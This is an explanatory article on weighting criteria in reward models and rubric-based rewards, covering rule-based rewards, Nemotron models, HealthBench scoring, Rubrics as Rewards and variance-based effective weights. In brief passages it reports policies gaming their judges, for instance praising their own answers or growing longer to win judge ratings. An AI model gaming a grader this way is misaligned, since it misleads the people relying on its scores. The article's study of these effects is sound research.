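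They then used GRPO to train one policy with the fitted weights and another with equal weights. The average METEOR score was 0.063 with the fitted weights and 0.034 with equal weights. However, the fitted-weight policy's reviews became long, repetitive and hard to understand. Taechoyotin and Acuna judged the equal-weight policy's reviews better, though from their own reading rather than a blind comparison. The result is still a reason for caution about fitted weights. Overlap with the paper may help predict which existing review people prefer, but a policy can presumably increase it just by repeating more of the paper.

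### Fitting weights to written rules

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, fitted weights at OpenAI without collecting votes. A judge estimates the probability that each of a list of statements about a response is true, for example that it contains a short apology or that it uses judgmental language. Further features give the probability that the response belongs to a broader class, such as "ideal" or "disallowed content". The formula adds these features to the score of an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness:

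R(x, y) = R_help(x, y) + Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

where φᵢ is the value of feature i. There are 18 to 23 features, depending on whether the policy should answer the prompt, refuse it briefly or decline it with sympathy.

To obtain pairs, Mu and colleagues had a language model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the policy should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a response with the disallowed content. Written rules fix the ranking of the four, so nobody has to compare them. The fit minimises a hinge loss in place of the logistic one:

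loss = max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

If the better response leads by 0.4, the loss is 0.6, and it falls to zero once the lead reaches 1. Because R_help always has a weight of 1, the fit also determines how large the other weights must be to outweigh the helpfulness score when it is higher for the worse response. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough. Negative weights are acceptable here because many of the features describe faults.

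Mu and colleagues also set weights by hand: 1 for an ideal response, 1/3 for an acceptable one with stylistic flaws, −1/3 for an unacceptable or illogical one, and −1 for disallowed content. In a second version they multiplied these weights by ten. The table below gives the results for a medium-sized policy. Two column headings in the published results appear to be swapped, so the table's labels follow the paper's discussion.

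| Weights | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | Refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Set by hand | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Set by hand, times ten | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |

With the hand-set weights, the policy produced less disallowed content but refused more harmless requests. The standard errors in these two columns run from 0.5 to 1.6 points, so the difference between the first two rows is uncertain, though the difference in style is clear. The original hand-set weights were probably too small, relative to the helpfulness score, to have much effect. Multiplying a weighted sum by ten doesn't change rankings based on that sum alone, but it can when another score is added.

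In a human evaluation, a larger policy trained with fitted weights avoided disallowed content in 97.3% of its responses and complied with 97.0% of harmless requests. A policy trained on human safety labels avoided disallowed content in 100% of its responses but complied with 84.7% of harmless requests. OpenAI has used rule-based rewards in its safety training since GPT-4, according to the news site The Decoder.

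### Equal weights with safety as one criterion

Many developers give every criterion the same weight. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, trained a small reward model to score politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety from 0 to 1, and added the four scores. They used the total as the reward to train three policies with GRPO on prompts written to provoke harmful answers. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, safety rose from 0.62 to 0.82, politeness from 0.61 to 0.71, actionability from 0.67 to 0.74 and meaningfulness from 0.72 to 0.75.

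The reward model that produced these scores also supplied the training reward, so the scores mainly show that training worked as intended. Better evidence comes from a small blind comparison, in which three annotators preferred the trained policy's response on 72 of 100 prompts and the original model's on 10.

Li and colleagues also trained a reward model that predicted only the combined score. The smallest policy trained on it became slightly safer than its four-score counterpart (0.72 against 0.70), but its meaningfulness fell by 0.02, while the counterpart's rose by 0.04, and it refused somewhat too often. They conclude that separate scores kept the criteria in balance. The formula gives little support for this, because the policy receives one number either way, and meaningfulness makes up a quarter of it. If both reward models had predicted perfectly, the rewards would have been identical,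 so the difference must come from prediction errors or from chance variation between training runs.

Li and colleagues call the equal weights "somewhat arbitrary". They would have raised the weight on safety and continued training if the trained policy had failed on a set of very sensitive prompts, but it passed. No finite increase makes safety a requirement, because large enough gains on the other criteria can still outweigh a low safety score. Very uneven weights can also harm training. *SAVeR²* (2026) combines four safety-related rewards and varies the weights of three of them. Ratios such as 1:4:1 and 1:1:4 made training visibly unstable and led to worse final scores.

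### Why NVIDIA went back to one number

NVIDIA's next reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, came out in October 2024 and returns a single number. In the matched comparison described earlier, a model trained on helpfulness alone had done slightly better than one trained on all five criteria, and it needed no weights to combine scores. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues started from this helpfulness model, trained it further on preference pairs, and then extrapolated the resulting change in its parameters. The final model scored 94.1 on RewardBench, against 92.0 for the much larger 340B model.

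Dropping four criteria may have done so little harm because helpfulness in HelpSteer2 was already an overall rating, in which annotators had weighed correctness and everything else that mattered to them. The second stage also has no obvious use for separate scores, since it learns from overall preferences.

Without the four scores, the new model can't show a developer that a response is verbose but simple. According to NVIDIA's model card, its scores, like other Bradley–Terry scores, can only be used to compare responses to the same prompt. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues still recommend regression models for filtering training data, and Bradley–Terry models for reinforcement learning, where accuracy matters most.

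NVIDIA has mostly kept to single scores since then. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a Bradley–Terry model with one output and another model that writes a critique before it gives a score. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also produces one score and is trained on human preference pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (October 2026) still presents the single-output Bradley–Terry model as the standard design. Some research models still use fixed lists of criteria, including Li and colleagues' four-score model and SMORM.

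Other recent models still use named criteria but take them as text input. Jin and colleagues built a reward model that returns one number and accepts an optional instruction describing what the user prefers. The yes/no reward model of Wang, Zeng and colleagues also takes its criterion as text, and its training data contain 1,414 different criteria, compared with five in HelpSteer2. A fixed set of weights could not sensibly cover so many, because most of them are irrelevant to any given prompt. Someone has to choose which criteria apply and how much each should count.

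## Rubrics written for each prompt

Rubric writers choose the criteria separately for each prompt. For a question about a drug dose, they might write one criterion for the correct dose, another for the calculation behind it and a third for a warning about the risks. A judge then checks a response against each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into one reward.

### From a question to a reward

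For their medical dataset, Gunjal and colleagues gave GPT-4o a question and a reference answer, and asked for 7 to 20 criteria that a non-expert could check without looking anything up. GPT-4o labelled each criterion and gave it points: 5 for "essential", 3 or 4 for "important", 1 or 2 for "optional", and −1 or −2 for a "pitfall", meaning a common mistake. The rubrics average 7.5 criteria, close to the minimum.

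One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer uses the usual formula to get 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose), but recommends starting with about 150 mEq because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table shows five of the seven criteria, slightly shortened, with verdicts on two invented responses. Response A calculates 780 mEq correctly and recommends giving all of it. Response B recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but leaves out the calculation.

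| Criterion | Label | Points | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | Essential | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 5 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | Important | 4 | Not met | Met |
| Notes that the base deficit of −40 indicates severe acidosis | Optional | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Gives the full dose without mentioning the risks | Pitfall | −1 | Met | Not met |

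With negative points allowed, the usual formula is

R(x, y) = clip( Σⱼ wⱼ cⱼ(x, y) / Σⱼ max(wⱼ, 0), 0, 1 )

Here wⱼ is the number of points for criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The sum in the denominator counts only the positive points, and "clip" sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. Response A earns (5 + 2 − 1) / 16 = 0.375, and response B earns (5 + 4) / 16 = 0.56.

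Dividing by the positive points gives a flawless response a score of exactly 1. If the denominator also included the −1, a flawless response would score 16/15, and a rubric with more negative than positive points would reverse the ranking of its responses. The division does not affect training under GRPO, because scaling by the group's standard deviation cancels it. It mainly helps people compare average scores across prompts.

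If all the responses to a hard question score below zero, clipping sets all their scores to 0, so the policy learns nothing from the differences between them during training.

Response A recommends a dose that is unsafe under the rubric, yet it still gets more than a third of the available reward. The rubric's author could give the dose criterion more points, or group the criteria so that a response earns credit only by meeting all of them.

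### How HealthBench scores a response

OpenAI's HealthBench, which later studies often use as a test, applies this formula to 5,000 health conversations. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians, and its rubrics contain more than 48,000 criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public version of the test code, the judge checks one criterion per call, so grading a response can take 10 to 20 calls. Completeness accounts for 39% of the criteria, accuracy for 33%, context awareness for 16%, communication for 8% and following instructions for 4%.

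Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example in which a clinician asks about a haemophilia patient who keeps bleeding and whose blood pressure is falling. They list four criteria:

- +10 for telling the clinician in the first sentence or two to call for emergency help
- −10 for failing to direct the clinician to emergency help
- +7 for mentioning fluids to support blood pressure
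- +8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor

Their own medical assistant mentioned the fluids but neither of the other two things. On these four criteria it would score (7 − 10) / 25 = −0.12, which clipping raises to 0. If its response had opened by telling the clinician to call for help, it would have scored 17/25 = 0.68. That one sentence would raise the total before clipping by 20 points, out of a maximum of 25, because one criterion adds 10 points for including this advice and another subtracts 10 for omitting it.

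Implementations of HealthBench differ in when they clip scores. Ravichandran and colleagues clip the score of each response. Inspect Evals allows individual scores to be negative and clips only the average, so a response that scores below zero lowers the final result more. Scores also vary between set-ups. With gpt-4o-mini as the judge, Inspect Evals measured 0.505 for OpenAI's o3 on 250 conversations, compared with 0.60 in OpenAI's paper. The standard error was 0.021, so the choice of conversations is unlikely to explain the whole gap. GPT-4o scored 0.32 in both.

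Physicians who wrote answers without AI assistance scored only 0.13, probably partly because many criteria reward completeness, so short answers tend to score lower even when everything in them is correct. Training on rubrics like these strongly rewards a policy for including more points.

### Training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues released *Rubrics as Rewards* in July 2025 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They built two datasets of about 20,000 questions each, one in medicine and one in science, and used o3-mini to write the rubrics. They then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The model generated 16 responses to each question, and gpt-4o-mini judged them.

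For explicit aggregation, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the points with one weight per label: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls. The pitfall weight is positive because they phrase pitfalls as things to avoid, as in "The response avoids misinformation". The formula divides by the sum of the weights.

Rewording a pitfall this way does not in itself affect GRPO. Giving w points for avoiding a mistake, instead of −w for making it, adds w to every response's raw score, and GRPO removes that constant when it subtracts the group average. The new weights do have an effect. In the bicarbonate example, the pitfall used to be worth a fifth as much as an essential criterion and is now worth nine tenths as much. A now earns 1.3/3.9 = 0.33 and B earns 2.6/3.9 = 0.67.

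The rewording also has to cover every pitfall. The published instructions to GPT-4o ask for pitfalls that describe the mistake, beginning with phrases like "Does not mention". A criterion left in that form, with a weight of +0.9, would reward the policy for the omission.

The table compares policies trained with different rewards. The HealthBench column is for policies trained on the medical questions. The other column is for policies trained on the science questions and tested on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test. The figures come from a third-party summary of the conference paper by Gunjal and colleagues.

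| Reward used in training | HealthBench (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 7.7 | 31.7 |
| The same four general criteria for every question | 12.5 | 31.7 |
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10, no rubric | 25.5 | 34.8 |
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10, with the reference answer | 28.9 | 36.5 |
| Rubric for each question, explicit aggregation | 29.7 | 36.9 |
| Rubric for each question, implicit aggregation | 31.2 | 37.6 |

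The abstract reports a gain of up to 31% on HealthBench over the judge's unaided rating. Going from 25.5 to 31.2 is a gain of 22%, so the 31% figure may refer to one part of HealthBench.

Criteria written for each question worked far better than four general ones, such as "The response is concise". Gunjal and colleagues explain that general criteria miss what a particular question requires. Four equally weighted yes/no criteria also allow only five different rewards, so many responses in a group probably tie.

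It is less clear how much the rubric adds beyond the reference answer. Showing the judge the reference answer raised the HealthBench score by 3.4 points, and an explicit rubric raised it by 4.2. The same model, gpt-4o-mini, judged the responses in training and on HealthBench, so some of the gains there may come from learning what this judge accepts. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because it has fixed answers, but the last three rows differ little there.

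### What implicit aggregation gives up

For implicit aggregation, Gunjal and colleagues gave the judge the whole labelled rubric, had it rate each response from 1 to 10, and rescaled the rating to between 0 and 1. A group of 16 responses takes 16 judge calls this way, compared with about 120 for explicit aggregation if each criterion gets its own call.

The better result for implicit aggregation is a little surprising, since judges in the RubricEval tests described earlier were more accurate when they checked one criterion at a time. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that fixed weights can be brittle. A judge giving response A an overall rating could decide that a correct formula deserves no credit if the patient gets a dangerous dose, and rate the response 1. Under the weighted sum, A still gets credit for the formula.

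With an overall rating, though, nobody can read the weights any more. Under the original points, meeting the dose criterion adds 5/16 to the raw score, whatever else the response contains. For an overall rating, the instructions only label a criterion "essential", and the judge might treat it as twice or ten times as important as an optional one. *The Rules of the Game*, a survey of rubric methods by Liu, Jin and colleagues, concentrates on explicit aggregation because it is easier to inspect.

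A developer could estimate the hidden weights by editing a response so that it fails one criterion at a time and asking for a new rating after each edit. But the estimates would hold only for that response, because the judge might take off one point for a missing explanation in a polished answer and three in a clumsy one. GRPO compares the 16 responses directly, so it could rank them by slightly different standards. The judge might also give a lower rating to a response that meets one more criterion, or let qualities outside the rubric, such as length, affect the rating.

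### Why the labels hardly mattered

Gunjal and colleagues also tested which parts of a rubric matter. They trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, using rubrics that o3-mini wrote from reference answers, and tested the policies on 1,000 other prompts.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 37.2% |
| Without importance labels | 38.8% |
| Without pitfalls | 37.2% |
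| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |

Removing the labels, and with them the weights, did no harm. The score was even 1.6 points higher without them.

A gap of this size could be due to chance. In Inspect Evals' tests, the standard error was about 2 points on 250 conversations, which implies about 1 point on 1,000. Scores also vary between training runs. Elsewhere in the paper, a policy trained on rubrics that o3-mini also wrote from reference answers scored 35.9%, 1.3 points below the complete-rubric score here.

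Even without noise, the weights may be too similar to matter much. Suppose that criteria carry the four labels as often as they do in the medical dataset, that responses meet the criteria independently of one another, and that the verdicts on each criterion vary equally. The weighted score would then have a correlation of 0.94 with a simple count of the criteria met, and the two would rank most pairs of responses the same way. The correlation would usually be higher if some criteria tended to be met together.

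*Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (2026) reports that there are many important criteria that the policy either already meets or cannot yet meet. If all 16 responses to a prompt meet an essential criterion, or none do, its weight adds the same amount to every reward and has no effect on the GRPO update. This is one way that equally weighted criteria can have unequal effects.

If the judge gave overall ratings in this experiment, it may also have inferred each criterion's importance from the wording. For example, a judge can infer without a label that the recommended dose matters more than a remark about the base deficit.

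Weights may still matter. The test compared equal weights with only one moderate set, and a rubric that gave safety ten times the weight of everything else could well train a different policy. The result for essential criteria alone suggests that the range of criteria mattered more than the labels. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that language models write pitfall criteria poorly, because doing so requires predicting which mistakes the policy will make.

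### Who writes the criteria

In a related comparison on the same 1,000 prompts, a policy trained on physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%, slightly below the 35.9% of a policy trained on rubrics written by o3-mini. When o3-mini wrote its rubrics without reference answers, the score fell to 32.0%. The size of the rubric-writing model mattered less. Without reference answers, a policy trained on rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 31.9%, and one trained on rubrics from GPT-4o scored 34.2%.

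In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), a policy trained on human-written rubrics scored higher on seven of nine measures than one trained on rubrics written by o3-mini. Two of the nine measures were scores on other human-written rubrics, which may favour the policy trained on human-written ones.

A model that writes rubrics can copy mistakes from its source material. One science question in Gunjal and colleagues' dataset asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, presumably meaning emulsifiers. The rubric awards 4 points, the same as any other important criterion, for explaining how immulcifiers work. A response that pointed out the error might lose those points. A reference answer can also make a rubric too narrow. The bicarbonate rubric requires about 150 mEq, so a judge following it would fail a response with a different but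 defensible starting dose.

Bhattarai and colleagues base their rubrics on source documents instead. One model wrote questions from a collection of about 100,000 scientific and technical documents, and gave each question 5 to 10 weighted criteria listing the facts and terms a good answer should contain. During training, a smaller model judged the responses using the relevant passage, while the policy was given only the question. The judge can therefore check specialised claims that it could not check without the passage, and the policy has to answer from what it has learned.

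On unseen questions, the trained policy earned 71.7% of the available reward, compared with 26.1% for the starting model and 41.8% for a version trained on example answers. The same judge scored the responses in training and testing, and Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out reward hacking specific to that judge. They also did only one training run. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, which is scored without a judge, rose from 24.2%, about chance, to 32.3%.

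### Revising criteria during training

A rubric written before training can't cover everything the policy will do. In an example from Rezaei and colleagues, a chemistry rubric awards points for saying that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky, and a response that adds irrelevant facts still gets full marks. They also cite policies that learned to praise their own answers, for instance by calling their advice the most relevant, which can lead a judge to rate it that way.

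OnlineRubrics adds criteria as training proceeds. Before each update, the current policy and an earlier version of it answer the prompt. o3-mini compares eight pairs of these responses and turns any differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria with positive weights. Removing duplicates leaves about eight new criteria, which the judge uses along with the original rubric to score the responses.

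Rezaei and colleagues justify this with a bound on the training error. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum over a full list of criteria, some of which are missing from the rubric. Then

‖g_true − g_rubric‖ ≤ C · Σ |wⱼ| (summed over the missing criteria)

where g is the average direction in which the reward pushes the policy's parameters, and C depends on the policy but not on the rubric. The more weight the missing criteria carry, the further training can go astray. The bound assumes that the added criteria and their weights belong to the true reward, which nobody can verify.

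A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on fixed human-written rubrics scored 61.0 on rubrics for general questions and 39.2 on rubrics for expert questions. Training with OnlineRubrics, using the previous version of the policy for comparison, raised the scores to 63.2 and 41.5. The test rubrics contained none of the criteria that OnlineRubrics added, so the gains did not come simply from grading the policy on criteria it had trained on.

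The largest gain was on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's responses with those of another model. The win rate was 30.0% before training, 46.4% with fixed rubrics and 55.0% with OnlineRubrics. After AlpacaEval's correction for length, the three figures were 28.2%, 28.0% and 30.4%. By this measure, the fixed rubrics brought no improvement, and most of the apparent gain from OnlineRubrics came from longer responses.

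Adding criteria also reduces the original criteria's share of the available reward. The human-written rubrics for general questions average 10.4 criteria. Adding eight more with similar weights cuts the original criteria's share to about 57%, even though their points stay the same.

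## How much each criterion actually moves the total

A criterion that every response meets has no effect on GRPO training, no matter how many points it is worth. A criterion on which responses differ only slightly may also have little effect.

The nominal weights, the ones written in the formula, set how much a response must gain on one criterion to make up for a loss on another. With weights of 0.6 for correctness and 0.3 for safety, a response that loses 0.1 on correctness needs 0.2 more on safety. A criterion's effective weight is how much of the difference in total score between real responses comes from that criterion. It depends on the nominal weights, but also on how much the scores vary and how they correlate.

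### Splitting the variance

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how much the aggregate R differs between responses. Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high together, and the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. Because R is a weighted sum, its variance splits exactly:

Var(R) = Cov(Σᵢ wᵢ sᵢ, R) = Σᵢ wᵢ Cov(sᵢ, R)

Dividing by Var(R) gives the effective weight of criterion i:

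eᵢ = wᵢ Cov(sᵢ, R) / Var(R)

The effective weights add up to 1. The measure comes from educational testing, where Stanley and Wang introduced it in 1968, according to Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*. Expanding the covariance shows what it depends on:

wᵢ Cov(sᵢ, R) = wᵢ² Var(sᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ wᵢ wⱼ Cov(sᵢ, sⱼ)

The term wᵢ² Var(sᵢ) comes from the criterion's own spread, and the sum comes from its overlap with the other criteria.

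Suppose two uncorrelated criteria each have a weight of 0.5, and their scores have standard deviations of 0.30 and 0.05. They contribute 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.0225 and 0.25 × 0.0025 = 0.0006 to the variance of the total, so the criterion with the wider spread accounts for about 97% of it. The other criterion would need six times the first one's weight to have equal influence.

The variance of a yes/no verdict is p(1 − p), where p is the share of responses that meet the criterion. Suppose 15 of 16 responses meet an essential criterion worth 5 points, and 8 of 16 meet an important one worth 3. Their contributions to the variance of the total are 5² × 0.059 = 1.5 and 3² × 0.25 = 2.25, so the 3-point criterion does more to separate the responses. If every response in a group gets the same verdict on a criterion, its effective weight in that group is zero. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*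 (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) reports that such criteria made up between 52% and 81% of all criteria in its rubric data.

A criterion's effective weight therefore depends on the set of responses being scored as well as on the formula. Its scores can vary a lot across a dataset but hardly at all among the responses to one prompt, and GRPO only compares responses to the same prompt.

### The Nemotron weights again

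The same calculation changes how much each criterion appears to matter in NVIDIA's 340B reward model. NVIDIA chose the weights by searching for the best benchmark accuracy. The table multiplies each weight by the standard deviation of that criterion's HelpSteer2 ratings, which Wang and colleagues published.

| Criterion | Nominal weight | Standard deviation of ratings | Effect of one standard deviation on the total |
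|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.30 | 1.27 | 0.38 |
| Correctness | 0.74 | 1.27 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Complexity | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Verbosity | −0.33 | 0.76 | −0.25 |

Coherence has a larger nominal weight than helpfulness, but a typical difference in coherence changes the total less than a typical difference in helpfulness does. The average coherence rating was 3.64 out of 4, so responses had little room to differ.

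These spreads are for the annotators' ratings, but the formula adds up the model's predictions. Regression predictions usually vary less than the ratings they are trained on, and the difference is largest where the ratings are hardest to predict. Annotators agreed much less on coherence than on helpfulness, so coherence probably affects the total even less than these spreads indicate.

### What correlation does

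In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.943, so the formula partly counts the same thing twice. A response rated one point lower on correctness is rated 0.94 points lower on helpfulness on average. Its total therefore falls by 0.74 from correctness and another 0.28 from helpfulness.

Most of helpfulness's influence on the total comes from this overlap. Based on the ratings' spreads and correlations, the contribution of helpfulness to the variance of the total is 0.56. Of this, 0.15 comes from its own variance, 0.34 from its covariance with correctness, and 0.07 from its covariance with the other three criteria.

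Because of the same correlation, moving weight between helpfulness and correctness hardly changes the ranking. Even if we swap NVIDIA's weights for the two, the weighted sum of their scores has a correlation of 0.99 with the original sum. The way a search or a regression divides the weight between them can therefore depend on small accidents in the data.

Moderate correlations between criteria also change how much each one counts. Paruolo and colleagues describe a dean who rescales scores for publications, teaching and administrative work to the same spread, then weights them equally. Teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, and publications are uncorrelated with either. The effective weights are 23% for publications and 39% for each of the others, rather than a third each.

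An effective weight can be negative even when the nominal weight is positive. Suppose completeness and conciseness have equal weights, standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.1, and a correlation of −0.6. Their effective weights are then 112.5% and −12.5%. More concise responses tend to score lower overall because they tend to be less complete. If two responses are equally complete, the more concise one still scores higher.

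Paruolo and colleagues object that a negative share of variance makes no sense. They prefer to measure by what fraction the variance of the total would fall, on average, if one could hold a criterion fixed. When the relationship is linear, this fraction is the squared correlation between the criterion and the total, which is 0.90 for completeness and 0.10 for conciseness. The fractions are never negative, but they usually don't add up to 1 across criteria. In the dean's case they are 0.23 for publications and 0.66 for teaching, which differ by a factor of nearly 3, while the effective weights differ by a factor of 1.7. So a statement like "correctness has twice the influence of coherence" is ambiguous unless influence is defined.

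### Rankings that missed their own targets

Paruolo and colleagues applied their measure to well-known rankings of universities and countries. In the 2009 Human Development Index, a United Nations index of living standards, the weights ranged from 11% for school enrolment to 33% each for life expectancy and income. But holding any one of the four indicators fixed would have removed between 78% and 84% of the index's variance. Paruolo and colleagues called the weights "little more than cosmetic" because the indicators were so strongly correlated.

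Negative correlations had the opposite effect in the Sustainable Society Index. Two of its five components had the same weight of 2/7, but holding one fixed would have removed about two thirds of the index's variance, while holding the other fixed would have removed less than a tenth.

Changing the weights can't always fix this. For five of the indices, Paruolo and colleagues calculated which weights would give each component its declared importance. For four of them, some weights had to be negative. Only the Sustainable Society Index had a solution with all positive weights, and these were 0.16 and 0.41 for the two components that were supposed to count equally. Likewise, if a reward model's criteria overlap heavily, there may be no sensible set of weights that gives each one the influence its developers want.

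### When equal weights are good enough

If the data can't determine the weights, a developer may as well make them equal. Psychologists reached this conclusion in the 1970s while studying predictions such as which students will do well. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared several ways of choosing weights. The table shows how well the predictions from each method correlated with the real outcomes. The random weights had the right sign but an arbitrary size, and the fitted weights were tested on cases that weren't used to fit them.

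| Prediction | Data | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 patients, 11 test scores | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades | 90 students, 10 variables | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by professors | 111 students, 3 variables | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat fitted weights in both studies of students, which had little data. Dawes reports that fitted weights need roughly 15 to 20 cases per variable before they do better. As described earlier, Taechoyotin and Acuna had 130 samples for nine criteria, or about 14 per criterion, just below that range.

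Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, went further and argued that equal weights lose little even when the best weights are known. If k uncorrelated variables are rescaled to the same spread, and their best weights are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, then setting every weight to 0.5 loses, on average, k/48 of the variance in the outcome. (Wainer printed k/96 because the proof omits the density of the uniform distribution.) With three variables, the best weights would explain 81% of the variance on average, and equal weights about 6 percentage points less.

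Wainer therefore disagreed with the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth, who preferred fitted weights when a large sample showed that the best weights were unequal. The study of 861 patients supports Einhorn and Hogarth, since fitted weights explained 21% of the variance and equal weights explained 12%.

How much the weights matter depends largely on how correlated the criteria are. Dawes compares the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y, which swap the weights on two variables. If the variables have the same spread and a correlation of ρ, the correlation between the totals is (4 + 5ρ) / (5 + 4ρ).

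| Correlation between X and Y | Correlation between the two totals |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 0 |

When criteria tend to be high together, as helpfulness and correctness do, almost any positive weights give nearly the same ranking. The weights can determine the ranking when criteria conflict. For example, if a user requests dangerous instructions, a refusal scores high on safety and low on helpfulness, while compliance does the reverse, so the weights determine whether the policy learns to refuse or comply.

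Equal weights also require the developer to know whether each criterion should raise or lower the total, and to put all the scores on the same scale first. Dawes calls adding raw scores on incomparable scales "nonsensical". These studies also used the weights only to predict outcomes, whereas training changes a policy's responses to raise the total. Weights that rank today's responses almost identically can therefore still lead to different policies.

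Rescaling a score by dividing it by its standard deviation makes a criterion with a small spread count as much as any other. This is sensible if the spread is small only because the scale was narrow. But if the responses hardly differ on the criterion, much of the spread may be error, and rescaling magnifies it.

### Why equalising the criteria made rankings worse

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, ran into this problem with judges. They scored each criterion by log P(Yes) − log P(No), the measure of a judge's confidence described earlier, and averaged the scores with equal weights. A response that truly meets more criteria should then rank higher. They write the score on criterion k as

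sₖ = aₖ + Δₖ Yₖ + εₖ

where Yₖ is 1 if the response really meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The average score of responses that don't meet it is aₖ, and εₖ is whatever is left over. Δₖ is the reward gain: how much higher the judge scores responses that meet the criterion, on average. A judge that is very sure about format and hesitant about tone has a large gain for format and a small one for tone, so format counts for more even with equal weights. With the small model Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains in one dataset averaged 22.0, with a standard deviation of 9.3.

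Substituting this into the difference between two rewards splits it exactly into three parts. Let S be the number of criteria a response meets, K the number in the rubric, and Δ̄ the average gain. Then

R_A − R_B = base + imbalance + residual

- base = Δ̄ (S_A − S_B) / K
- imbalance = (1/K) Σₖ (Δₖ − Δ̄)(Y_Aₖ − Y_Bₖ)
- residual = (1/K) Σₖ (ε_Aₖ − ε_Bₖ)

If the average gain is positive, the base part is higher for the response that meets more criteria. The imbalance part is higher for the response that meets the criteria with larger gains. In this invented example, A meets the tone and detail criteria, and B meets only the format criterion.

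| Criterion | Score of A | Score of B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | −4 | 9 | 13 |
| Tone | 3 | −3 | 6 |
| Detail | 3 | −3 | 6 |
| Average | 0.67 | 1.00 | 8.33 |

The base part favours A by 8.33 / 3 = 2.78, and the imbalance part favours B by 3.11. The residual is zero because there is only one response on each side of every criterion, so B wins by 0.33 despite meeting fewer criteria.

The imbalance can also help by widening the better response's lead. On PointRubric, a dataset with a true label for every criterion, Mistral-7B's scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better response and 86.4% when it favoured the worse one.

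Subtracting aₖ from each score and dividing by Δₖ gives every criterion a gain of 1. When Fan and colleagues did this, the share of groups that they ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26%, even though they used the true labels, which a developer would not normally have.

Dividing by the gain also rescales the errors in the judge's scores. Suppose the scores are typically off by 4 points, both on a criterion with a gain of 20 and on one with a gain of 5. After the division, the errors are 0.2 and 0.8, so the criterion that the judge can barely assess adds four times as much error as the one it assesses well. Before the division, the small gain limited how much this weak evidence could move the total. The method also estimated each gain from a single group of responses, so some gains may have been small by chance. A gentler correction might do less damage.

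### Capping each criterion instead

Fan and colleagues' alternative, Dual-Center Clipping, limits how far apart two responses can score on any criterion. For each prompt, it pools the scores of all responses on all criteria and splits them into a low and a high cluster, choosing the split that leaves scores closest to their cluster's median. It then raises any score below the lower median to that median, lowers any score above the upper median to that median, and leaves the rest unchanged. Finally, it averages the scores as before.

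In the example above, the clusters are −4, −3, −3 and 3, 3, 9, so the limits are −3 and 3. B's format score drops from 9 to 3. The averages are now 1 for A and −1 for B, so A scores higher.

The table gives the percentage of groups ranked entirely correctly. Each RubricHub-6 group contains six responses judged on 16 criteria. A language model supplied the true labels. Yes/no verdicts do badly largely because they produce many ties, and the measure counts a tie between unequal responses as an error.

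| Scores averaged | PointRubric, Mistral-7B | RubricHub-6, Mistral-7B | PointRubric, Qwen3.6-27B | RubricHub-6, Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 75.30 | 14.87 | 84.89 | 36.99 |
| Raw, with equal gains | 70.26 | 12.39 | 79.14 | 21.95 |
| Yes/no verdicts | 31.41 | 2.30 | 62.83 | 17.17 |
| Clipped | 77.22 | 16.11 | 85.37 | 42.12 |

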